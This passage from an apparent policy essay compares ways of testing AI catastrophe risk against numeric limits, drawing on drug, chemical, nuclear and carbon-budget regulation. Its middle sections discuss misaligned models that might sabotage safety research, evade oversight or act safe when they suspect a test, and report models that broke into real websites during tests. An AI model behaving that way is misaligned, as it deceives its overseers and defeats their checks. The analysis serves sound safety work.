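The lognormal example has the same problem in a milder form. The top 1% of the distribution supplies 18% of the mean with an error factor of 10, and 68% with an error factor of 100. This makes the mean slow to estimate by simulation. Drouin and colleagues recommend tracking its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the simulated values divided by the square root of the number of runs. Reducing that error to 10% of the mean takes about 600 runs with an error factor of 10, and about 250,000 with an error factor of 100.

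Adding more runs is easy, but it does not test whether the tail has the right shape. Suppose that the analyst replaces the lognormal with a log-uniform distribution, in which every tenfold band of risk within a fixed range is equally likely. With the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal with an error factor of 100, the mean drops from 5 in 10,000 to 1.6 in 10,000, and both means exceed the limit. If the median and 95th percentile were both halved, the lognormal would fail and the log-uniform would pass, and the official could not determine from the available evidence which one to use.

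Defenders of the mean can answer that a limit on mass deaths exists to catch unlikely but terrible outcomes, and that dropping a scenario because its probability is hard to estimate amounts to giving it a probability of zero. This seems right to me, but it does not help an official who faces two assessors with different scenarios. A rule requiring assessors to report how much each scenario contributes to the mean, and the evidence for that scenario, would help. The official could then see that a failure to meet the limit depended on one claim about deception, and could ask for tests of that claim.

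### Ignorance and the burden of proof

The main advantage of the median is that far-fetched scenarios can't move it much. The drawback is that knowing less about a system's risk doesn't make the limit harder to meet. In the table, the median stays at 1 in 100,000 however wide the uncertainty becomes. A developer that skipped its safety tests would have a wider curve than a careful competitor but could still have the same median, so both systems would pass.

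A mean test gives the careless developer a reason to do research. If studies narrowed the error factor from 100 to 10 without moving the median, the mean would fall nineteenfold and the system would pass. But the developer cannot count on this, because the mean after a study, averaged over all the study's possible results, equals the mean before it. Most results would lower the mean a little, and a few would raise it a lot.

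An upper bound puts the burden of proof on the developer more directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used one for new type 2 diabetes drugs, which are taken by people who already have a raised risk of heart disease. *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a non-binding FDA guidance document, recommended that companies compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group. Before applying for approval, a company was expected to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided 97.5% bound.

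A harmless drug could fail this test for lack of data. With two equal groups of patients, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. If a trial recorded 20 events, split evenly, the estimated ratio would be 1, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval would be about 2.4. With the same even split, the company would need about 45 events to bring the upper end below 1.8 and about 225 to bring it below 1.3.

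The FDA also recognized that checking only the upper bound can be too lenient. It wrote that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. A trial with about 460 or more events could produce that result, and that result would be good evidence of real harm. The agency therefore expected companies to consider the estimate as well as the upper bound.

In 2020 the FDA withdrew the test. According to FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the earlier guidance, none of the completed heart trials had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found a reduced risk. The agency went on to approve two drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, for reducing cardiovascular deaths, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. The draft instead sets a minimum of 4,000 patient-years of experience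 with each drug in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 1,200 patients must be over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. Companies may still have to rule out a particular level of risk if a specific concern arises.

The strict test thus led to the evidence that made the test unnecessary. An upper-bound test for AI catastrophes could not do the same, because companies cannot count disasters that happen once in 10,000 years the way they count heart attacks in a trial.

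### What an upper bound leaves out

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used upper bounds for chemicals that may cause cancer. Its slope factor is an upper bound, approximating a 95% confidence limit, on the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each unit of daily dose. Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines, analysts usually estimate the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10% of test animals, take the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose, and draw a straight line from there down to zero. If the lower limit is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the slope factor is 0.1 divided by 5, or 0.02. Someone who takes in 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram a day then has an estimated extra risk of 1 in 100,000.

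The confidence limit covers only the chance variation in the animal experiment, not doubt about whether the line is straight at low doses or whether people react as rats do. The EPA has acknowledged that the true risk may be as low as zero. An upper bound on AI risk has the same limitation if the risk model behind it leaves out the possibility that the AI deliberately underperforms on tests.

A percentile also doesn't reflect how high the risk could be above it. Suppose there is a 96% chance that a system's yearly risk is 1 in a million and a 4% chance that it is 1 in 10. The 95th percentile is 1 in a million, a hundredth of the limit, so the system passes. The mean is about 4 in 1,000, forty times the limit. A developer could exploit this to turn a fail into a pass by arguing the chance of the higher risk down from 6% to 4%.

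The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, faced a similar problem. It replaced a percentile of possible trading losses with "expected shortfall", the average loss beyond a percentile. In the running example with an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is exactly at the limit, but the average risk across the worst 5% of the curve is about twice the limit.

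Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in their 1986 article *The Perils of Prudence* that upper bounds also distort priorities, because regulators end up concentrating on the risks they know least about instead of the largest ones. Suppose system A has a median risk of 7 in 100,000 and an error factor of 1.4, while system B has a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10. B's 95th percentile is slightly higher than A's (10 in 100,000 against 9.8), but its mean is much lower (2.7 against 7.1), so we would expect B to kill far fewer people. An official who rejected B because of its upper bound and left its users with A would make them less safe. The distortion gets worse if analysts build caution into each step of a calculation and then multiply the steps.

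In a 1989 article, *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, Adam Finkel replied that the critics had not shown that the usual estimates were far too high, since standard methods also leave out factors that raise the risk, such as unusually susceptible people. Finkel also argued that how far to err on the side of caution is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and that calling a lower figure the "best estimate" does not avoid that judgement.

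Nichols and Zeckhauser's objection supports using the mean but not the median, which would rank B even lower. When uncertainty is wide and skewed, the mean is itself high, so a regulator who accepts their objection still has to be cautious about poorly understood systems. This makes the two positions closer than they look. The objection is stronger when an official is choosing between alternatives than when the question is whether a single system meets a limit, although refusing a system always leaves people with some alternative.

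### Combining the tests

The US government buries waste from its nuclear weapons programme in deep salt beds at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The EPA's limits for the site cover 10,000 years. The chance that more than a set amount of radioactive material escapes in that time must be below 1 in 10, and the chance that ten times that amount escapes must be below 1 in 1,000.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Results of performance assessments* requires the operator to present many curves showing the probability of exceeding each level of release, like Kaplan and Garrick's curve for damage. Each curve uses different values for uncertain inputs, such as how easily fluid moves through the rock. The operator must show with "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that the mean of the curves meets the limits, and must display the full range of curves.

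This sounds like an upper-bound test but is much closer to a mean test. The 95% refers to whether the operator has run enough simulations to know the mean, and running more can reduce that uncertainty. The repository can comply even if many curves break the limits. For example, if a tenth of the curves put the chance of exceeding the set amount at 50% and the rest put it at 1%, the mean is 5.9%, below the 10% allowed. An official who borrowed this wording for AI might wrongly believe the simulations had shown that a system had a 95% chance of complying.

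For radiation doses to individuals, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Results of compliance assessments* requires the same confidence that both the mean and the median meet the limit. The EPA's guidance on the underlying standard, which CustomsMobile reprints, accepts a best estimate, such as the higher of the mean and the median. It adds that agencies need not require a very large percentage of the estimated doses to fall below the limit. The mean is usually higher than the median, but not always. If 60% of simulations give a dose of 10 units and the rest give zero, the median is 10 and the mean is 6.

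### Cautious and permissive figures under the EU AI Act

European law does not settle which estimate to compare with the limit. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating it. A cautious assessor can deliberately overestimate the risk by using an upper confidence bound or upper quantile of the probability, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use a lower bound or quantile.

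Under a lower-quantile test, a system appears safer the less anyone knows about it. In the running example, the 5th percentile is 1 in a million with an error factor of 10 and 1 in 10 million with an error factor of 100. This is worse than using the median, which does not change with the error factor. A lower quantile makes sense only if the burden of proof is on the regulator, for example if a court would require strong evidence that a product already on sale breaks the limit before letting the regulator ban it.

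Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. The Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies. A company that treats a harm it has never observed as having zero probability also has an incentive to collect less data. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would show when a verdict depended on the choice of interpretation, but it would not produce a verdict. With an error factor of 100, the official would receive a 5th percentile that is one-thousandth of the limit and a 95th percentile that is ten times the limit.

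The regulator has to say whether it will compare the median, the mean or an upper bound with the limit when it sets that limit, before any company submits an estimate. For a limit on mass deaths, the mean seems the best choice, because it counts the worst possibilities in proportion to their probability and gives developers a reason to reduce uncertainty. Officials would also need the upper percentile and each scenario's contribution to the mean, since a mean of 5 in 10,000 could come from broad agreement among assessors or from a single scenario proposed by one of them.

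## How much confidence to require, and what evidence can supply it

An official who compares a percentile with the limit also has to choose the percentile. The 95th is usual, mostly out of habit. It is better to base the choice on how bad it would be to allow a system that breaks the limit and how bad it would be to refuse one that meets it.

Suppose wrongly allowing a system is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing one. If the chance that the system breaks the limit is *p*, allowing it has an expected cost of 99*p* and refusing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 1%, so the official should allow the system only if the chance of a breach is 1% or less. In general, if wrongly allowing is *K* times as costly as wrongly refusing,

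highest acceptable chance of a breach = 1 / (1 + *K*)

required confidence = *K* / (1 + *K*).

A 95% requirement therefore implies that wrongly allowing a system is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one. Comparing the median with the limit, which amounts to requiring 50% confidence, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. In the earlier lognormal example with an error factor of 100, the system had a 21% chance of exceeding the limit, so an official should allow it only if *K* is below about four.

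The ratio is hard to estimate. Suppose a system has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit in the running example. If the event would kill exactly 1,000 people, the system causes one expected death a year. US agencies value preventing a death at very roughly $10 million, and keeping a leading AI model off the market could easily cost its users more than that, so on this arithmetic the official should be lenient. But if the event would kill a tenth of humanity, the same risk means about 800,000 expected deaths a year, and the official should be extremely strict. The running example's limit covers both events, so someone has to specify the size of the disaster before they can justify a confidence level. A refused company can also come back with more evidence, so the harm from a wrong refusal is mostly delay.

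The formula has a weakness too, because it treats all breaches alike, whether the risk is slightly above the limit or a thousand times above it. If harm grows in proportion to risk, an official who wants to minimise expected loss should compare the mean risk with the limit and needs no confidence level. A confidence requirement makes more sense as an addition to this test, for an official who thinks breaking the limit is bad in itself, perhaps because companies would stop taking the limit seriously if systems often broke it.

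### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists cannot avoid weighing it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should require more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

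Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict could suit both uses. Risk limits rely on this division of labour, with assessors supplying a probability curve and an official applying the required confidence. Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports 5%.

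Heather Douglas strengthened this answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing how many such decisions researchers make before they reach a final number. One of her cases was a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. For each borderline slide, a pathologist had to choose whether to risk missing a cancer or risk reporting one that wasn't there. People who grade AI tests face the same choice when a model's behaviour could be an honest error or an attempt to deceive.

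Jeffrey's division of labour is imperfect but still worth having. A company would probably set *K* too low, because it loses revenue if an official wrongly refuses its system, while other people bear most of the harm if the official wrongly allows it. A regulator can set *K* publicly and ask assessors to record how they resolved borderline cases.

### What a clean record shows

The most direct evidence of a low risk is a long period without the event. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of *n* independent years without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest risk that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is −ln(0.05)/*n*, or almost exactly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

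To show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a company would need about 30,000 system-years without an event. Requiring less confidence reduces that number, but not by much.

| Required confidence | Implied cost ratio *K* | Event-free system-years needed to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6,900 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 23,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 30,000 |
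| 99% | 99 | 46,000 |

A single event would raise the 95% requirement from 30,000 system-years to about 47,000.

Running many copies of an AI at once does not help a company show that it meets a risk limit. A million copies running for a year give the company a million copy-years of experience. But the limit applies to the whole system, so each copy may carry only a millionth of the permitted risk, and demonstrating that lower risk takes a million times as many copy-years. The copies also share the same flaws, so they are not independent trials.

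Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic system failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if engineers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, they would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, four years without an AI catastrophe would on their own justify only an 80% chance that the fifth year will be free of one. Support for a much lower risk estimate has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

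### Confidence levels in industry and nuclear power

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shut-offs in chemical plants, accepts fairly low confidence for some purposes. Engineers who calculate how often hardware will fail must use failure rates with at least 70% confidence. If they rely on field experience to justify how much backup hardware a system has, they must be more than 90% confident that the system meets its overall target. An annex on software with a long history of use uses confidence levels of 95% and 99%.

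The 70% level is less lax than it looks because it applies to data about individual parts, and the errors for many parts partly cancel out. It also covers only random failures, such as a worn-out relay. For design errors, which are present in every copy from the start, the standard prescribes how engineers must design, review and test the system. A dangerous tendency in an AI model is much more like a design error than a worn-out relay, so an official who applied the 70% figure to AI would be using the part of the standard that fits AI least.

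When a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. US rules limit their temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let plant owners show compliance with realistic simulations, if they account for the uncertainty. Owners run a simulation many times with randomly chosen values for uncertain inputs, such as how fast water reaches the core. Regulators and owners commonly use a standard of 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below the limit.

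If the hottest of 59 random runs is below 2,200 degrees, the owner can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs are too. Suppose *T* is the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. Each random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below *T*, so all *n* runs stay below it with probability 0.95^*n*, and the hottest is at or above it with probability 1 − 0.95^*n*. This is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. The statistician Samuel Wilks developed this method in the 1940s, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the number of uncertain inputs. The rule of three gives nearly the same number of runs, since 3 divided by 5% is 60.

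The first 95 is the percentage of possible accidents that stay below the limit, and the second is the percentage confidence that the owner has done enough runs to know that share. A 5% chance of exceeding the temperature limit is tolerable partly because it applies only after a large pipe has broken, which is rare, and partly because the fuel does not melt as soon as it passes the limit. An AI developer who showed with 95/95 confidence that a safeguard works would still not meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year unless attacks on the safeguard were also rare.

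Both standards also depend on a sound model of the equipment. If a simulation left out an important process, every run would share the error, and doing more than 59 runs would not remove it. Engineers have checked reactor simulations against experiments with heated fuel rods.

### When the argument may be wrong

An assessor cannot wait 30,000 years, so they have to rely on an argument that might be wrong. Engineers often allow for this informally by claiming less than they believe. For example, an engineer who is 99% confident that a safety system fails less than once in 100,000 uses might state, as if it were certain, that it fails less than once in 1,000.

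Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what such a person may safely claim. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − *x* that the probability of failure is below *y*, and says nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, the probability of failure is exactly *y* if the expert is right, and the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

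(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The engineer in the example can safely claim only about 1 in 100, rather than the informal 1 in 1,000, because the 1% doubt far outweighs everything else.

In the running example, 99% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 also guarantees only that the overall risk is below about 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. To guarantee 1 in 10,000, an assessor would need, for instance, 99.995% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 20,000. Even an assessor with an argument that the risk is zero would need to be 99.99% sure that the argument is right. Few people can honestly claim that much confidence in any argument about a new technology.

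Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a matching argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *A* stands for "the safety argument is sound" and *X* for the disaster, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report usually gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if its reasoning is right. When that figure is tiny, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong and disaster happens.

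Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that started up in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that such tiny black holes should evaporate at once. They added that cosmic rays have struck stars and planets at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them, which is evidence of safety even if the black holes did not evaporate. Ord's team argued that readers should not take a reported probability of, say, one in a billion at face value, because scientific arguments turn out to be flawed much more often than that. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The team did not conclude that the collider was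 dangerous.

An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Their model was wrong because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the reaction. Repeating their calculations would not have revealed the mistake.

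Critics can fairly object that Bishop's worst case is unrealistically harsh. It assumes that a system is certain to fail if the assessor is wrong about its risk, but people who misjudge a risk are usually wrong by some factor. Suppose an assessor's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, and the assessor is exactly 99% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The mean risk is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly a thousandth of the worst-case figure. Ord's formula is also less harsh than Bishop's, because it uses the assessor's estimate of the risk that would remain if the argument failed. For the collider, other evidence suggests that this risk is small.

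The dispute therefore depends on how risky the assessor should think the system is if the argument is wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of an argument that a system's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000. The overall risk meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the risk is below about 1 in 110 when the argument is wrong. An ordinary chatbot surely meets that condition. People would disagree about a system that might deceive its makers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade implies a yearly risk, from all AI, of about that size. An official can reasonably reject Bishop's worst case, but should then ask the developer to state and defend a figure for the risk if the main argument is wrong.

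A clean record helps much more here than it did on its own, because a system that is certain to fail would already have failed. If we apply Bayes' theorem to Bishop's starting point, with an assessor who is 99% confident that the yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000, ten clean years cut the worst-case figure from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200. That is still more than four times the limit, and it assumes the system stayed the same for all ten years. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, and each new model may behave differently.

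### Anthropic's chain of verbal judgements

AI companies already make arguments of this kind, mostly in words. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that goes against the principles Anthropic has set for the model. It assesses whether the company's most capable models, including one used only internally, might deliberately cause catastrophic harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

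The argument divides misalignment into a known kind and two unknown kinds, one that would appear across a wide range of situations and one that would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic then assigns verbal levels.

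| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Examples exist, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

To support the table, Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight on purpose, that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient, and that the risk from someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

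An official could not compare the result with a numeric limit. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, and "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe means 60%. The chance that a model has severe, widespread misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is then 0.4%, or 40 times the running example's limit. The system would pass only if such a model had less than a 2.5% chance a year of killing 1,000 people. If "very unlikely" means 5%, which also fits the words, that chance would have to be below 0.5%.

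The factors also depend on one another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, as Anthropic acknowledges, many of its other claims fail if the models are good at evading oversight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are. The reassuring observations would then mean much less, so suppose the chance of severe misalignment rises from 1% to 10%, and the chance that safeguards fail from 40% to 90%. The overall chance of uncontained misalignment is about 1.3%, of which 0.9 percentage points come from the case where the models are good at evading oversight. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that one claim is wrong, as Ord's formula would lead us to expect.

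Mowshowitz thinks most of Anthropic's claims are probably true for now but doubts several of the arguments. Mowshowitz argues that safeguards would probably not stop severe misalignment that was widespread and undetected, and that ruling out eight routes shows little about a ninth. Mowshowitz also questions whether the company would notice serious misbehaviour, since its models had unintended internet access during tests and broke into real websites, and it found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

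After these incidents, Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", although its individual claims implied "very low". When it released its next models, it explained that the change reflected increased uncertainty after the incidents. Raising the rating was reasonable, and Mowshowitz agreed with it. But without numbers, nobody can say how much uncertainty would raise the rating another step.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned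 the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

These two judgements are compatible. In Ord's terms, a reviewer can doubt that an argument is sound and still think that disaster is unlikely if it isn't, perhaps because today's models can't yet carry out a catastrophic plan. But the low rating then depends on the reviewer's other reasons, which an official would need to see and check, and which may stop holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly agreed that the risk covered in that section was low, while finding it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

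### When models suspect a test

Much of the evidence for claims like Anthropic's comes from tests in which a model has a chance to misbehave and does not. The rule of three applies to such tests only if they are a fair sample of real use. Reactor simulations meet that condition to the extent that their inputs are realistic, because a fuel rod's behavior does not depend on whether it is being observed, as a model's might.

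An AI model might behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a company runs 30,000 such tests and sees no serious misbehaviour. If the tests were a random sample of real use, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of serious misbehaviour was below 1 in 10,000. But if the model raised the possibility of a test in 96% of them, the other 1,200 tests would support only a bound of 1 in 400. Even that bound may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

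A model's suspicion that it is being tested is not evidence of bad intentions, and a well-behaved model would act the same way whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic argues that such suspicion only partly undermines its tests. METR (2026) had already warned in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, that the problem might weaken the results. Mowshowitz argues that suspicion undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has a reason to hide its misalignment.

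How much a passed test lowers the chance that a model is misaligned depends on how likely a misaligned model is to pass. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If a misaligned model would pass only one time in ten, then by Bayes' theorem a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.5%. If the misaligned model recognises the tests and passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. Someone could call either figure "very unlikely", but the second is almost the same as the chance before testing.

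Researchers can try to make tests more informative. In 2025 Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that ordinary tests had understated it. Companies can also study real use, where a model that suspected a test would be wrong, but confirming that a model meets a strict limit this way can take a very large number of conversations. If a model handles a billion conversations a year, a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 means a risk of at most 1 in 10 trillion per conversation, and showing that at 95% confidence would take 30 trillion conversations without an incident.

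A second argument that doesn't depend on the tests would help more than further tests of the same kind. For example, a developer might show that an AI has no access to the equipment or accounts it would need to cause a disaster, whatever its intentions. If this argument and the one from tests each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong. That is about the most doubt the running example's limit allows in Bishop's worst case. The chances are independent only if the model cannot undo the restrictions, so the developer would have to test the restrictions on the assumption that the model is trying to get past them.

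## Carbon budgets as limits stated with a probability of success

The carbon budget is the best-known public limit stated with a probability of success. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5 °C. Governments cannot regulate temperature directly, so scientists convert the temperature limit into an amount of carbon dioxide. The remaining carbon budget is the most carbon dioxide, net of removals, that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen level with a chosen probability. In its 2021 report the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, put the budget for 1.5 °C, counted from the start of 2020, at 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of success, 400 billion for a 67% chance and 300 billion for an 83% chance.

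### From a temperature to a tonnage

A temperature limit can be converted into a carbon budget because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Past emissions provide a rough check. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, and the world was about 1.07 °C warmer in the 2010s than in the late nineteenth century, which also gives 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The match is partly luck, because the 1.07 °C includes warming from other gases and cooling from air pollution.

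The standard formula comes from Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*:

remaining budget = (temperature limit − past warming − future non-CO2 warming − delayed warming) / warming per tonne − unmodelled feedbacks.

Past warming is the warming people have caused since 1850–1900. Non-CO2 warming comes from gases such as methane and from the decline in sulphur pollution, which currently cools the planet. Delayed warming is warming that occurs after net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. The IPCC's central estimate is zero, but the true value could be positive or negative. The last term covers processes that the other terms miss, such as thawing permafrost that releases carbon.

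The newest figures, from June 2026, illustrate the formula. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) put human-caused warming at an average of 1.24 °C over 2016–2025 and expected another 0.10 °C from non-CO2 sources. Assuming no delayed warming, a limit of 1.5 °C leaves 0.16 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that allows about 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2025, and feedbacks take away another 7 billion, which leaves about 136 billion. The published figure is 130 billion because the inputs are rounded.

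A budget with a higher chance of success assumes more warming per tonne. At 0.63 °C per trillion tonnes, the top of the IPCC's likely range, the 0.16 °C allows only 254 billion tonnes. Subtracting the same 220 billion leaves 34 billion, close to the published 30 billion for an 83% chance. Judging compliance against the 83% budget therefore means using an upper-bound estimate of one number, the warming per tonne.

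| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Budget from the start of 2020, 2021 report (billion tonnes) | Budget from the start of 2026, 2026 update (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 900 | 340 |
| 33% | 650 | 210 |
| 50% | 500 | 130 |
| 67% | 400 | 80 |
| 83% | 300 | 30 |

At the 2025 emissions rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the 50% budget would last a little over three years from January 2026. The 83% budget would last less than nine months, until about September 2026.

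### What the percentages leave out

In 2021 the IPCC put the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C at 500 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 50% chance and 300 billion for an 83% chance. Someone who reads "83%" as the full chance of staying below 1.5 °C will be too optimistic, because the percentages leave out some of the uncertainty. According to a footnote to the IPCC's table, they cover uncertainty about warming per tonne and about extra feedbacks. They only partly cover uncertainty about past warming (550 billion tonnes either way) and about the effect of non-CO2 emissions (220 billion either way). They don't cover uncertainty about delayed warming (420 billion either way) or recent emissions (20 billion either way). Governments could also cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions by more or less than the IPCC assumed, which would move the budget by 220 billion tonnes or more.

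A rough calculation shows how much delayed warming matters now that the budget is so small. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the true value is within 420 billion tonnes of the central estimate, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that they are independent of the warming per tonne. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 420 billion tonnes is about 0.19 °C, which is more than the 0.16 °C left before warming reaches 1.5 °C. Emitting the 30 billion tonnes that remained in the budget at the start of 2026 would then give about a 59% chance of staying below 1.5 °C instead of 83%. Even if all net emissions had stopped at the start of 2026, the chance would have been only about 62%.

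Forster and colleagues found the same problem. When they included delayed warming and the other omitted uncertainties, the budgets for low temperature limits with a high chance of success became negative, meaning that people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to return to the limit. The published percentages hold only if the rest of the calculation is right, as with the probabilities in the safety reports that Ord's team criticised.

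### Why the budgets changed between reports

The IPCC first published carbon budgets in 2013. Its 2021 budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C was about 300 billion tonnes larger, after allowing for emissions in between. Rogelj (2021) explains in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers* that climate models' errors about past warming had carried over into the earlier estimates of future warming. Newer methods start from the best estimate of warming so far and use models only for future warming.

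Most of that increase had already appeared in an IPCC special report in 2018. The 2021 report reassessed every term of the formula and ended up with nearly the same 50% budget, although some of the individual changes were large:

- The estimate of warming up to 2006–2015 fell from 0.97 °C to 0.94 °C. This alone added about 65 billion tonnes to the 50% budget, more than a year and a half of emissions.
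- The range for warming per tonne narrowed around the same central value. The 50% budget did not move, but the 67% budget for 1.5 °C grew by about 50 billion tonnes.
- Scientists updated their estimates for dozens of non-CO2 gases, and the changes happened to cancel out. Rogelj called this "pure luck".
- In 2018 the IPCC had mentioned a crude deduction of 100 billion tonnes for feedbacks but left it out of the main figures. In 2021 it included a deduction of 26 billion tonnes per degree of further warming, give or take 97 billion.

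When a limit must be met with a given level of confidence, research that reduces uncertainty can raise the limit. Here, the narrower range made the stricter budget larger even though the central estimate of the harm per tonne was the same.

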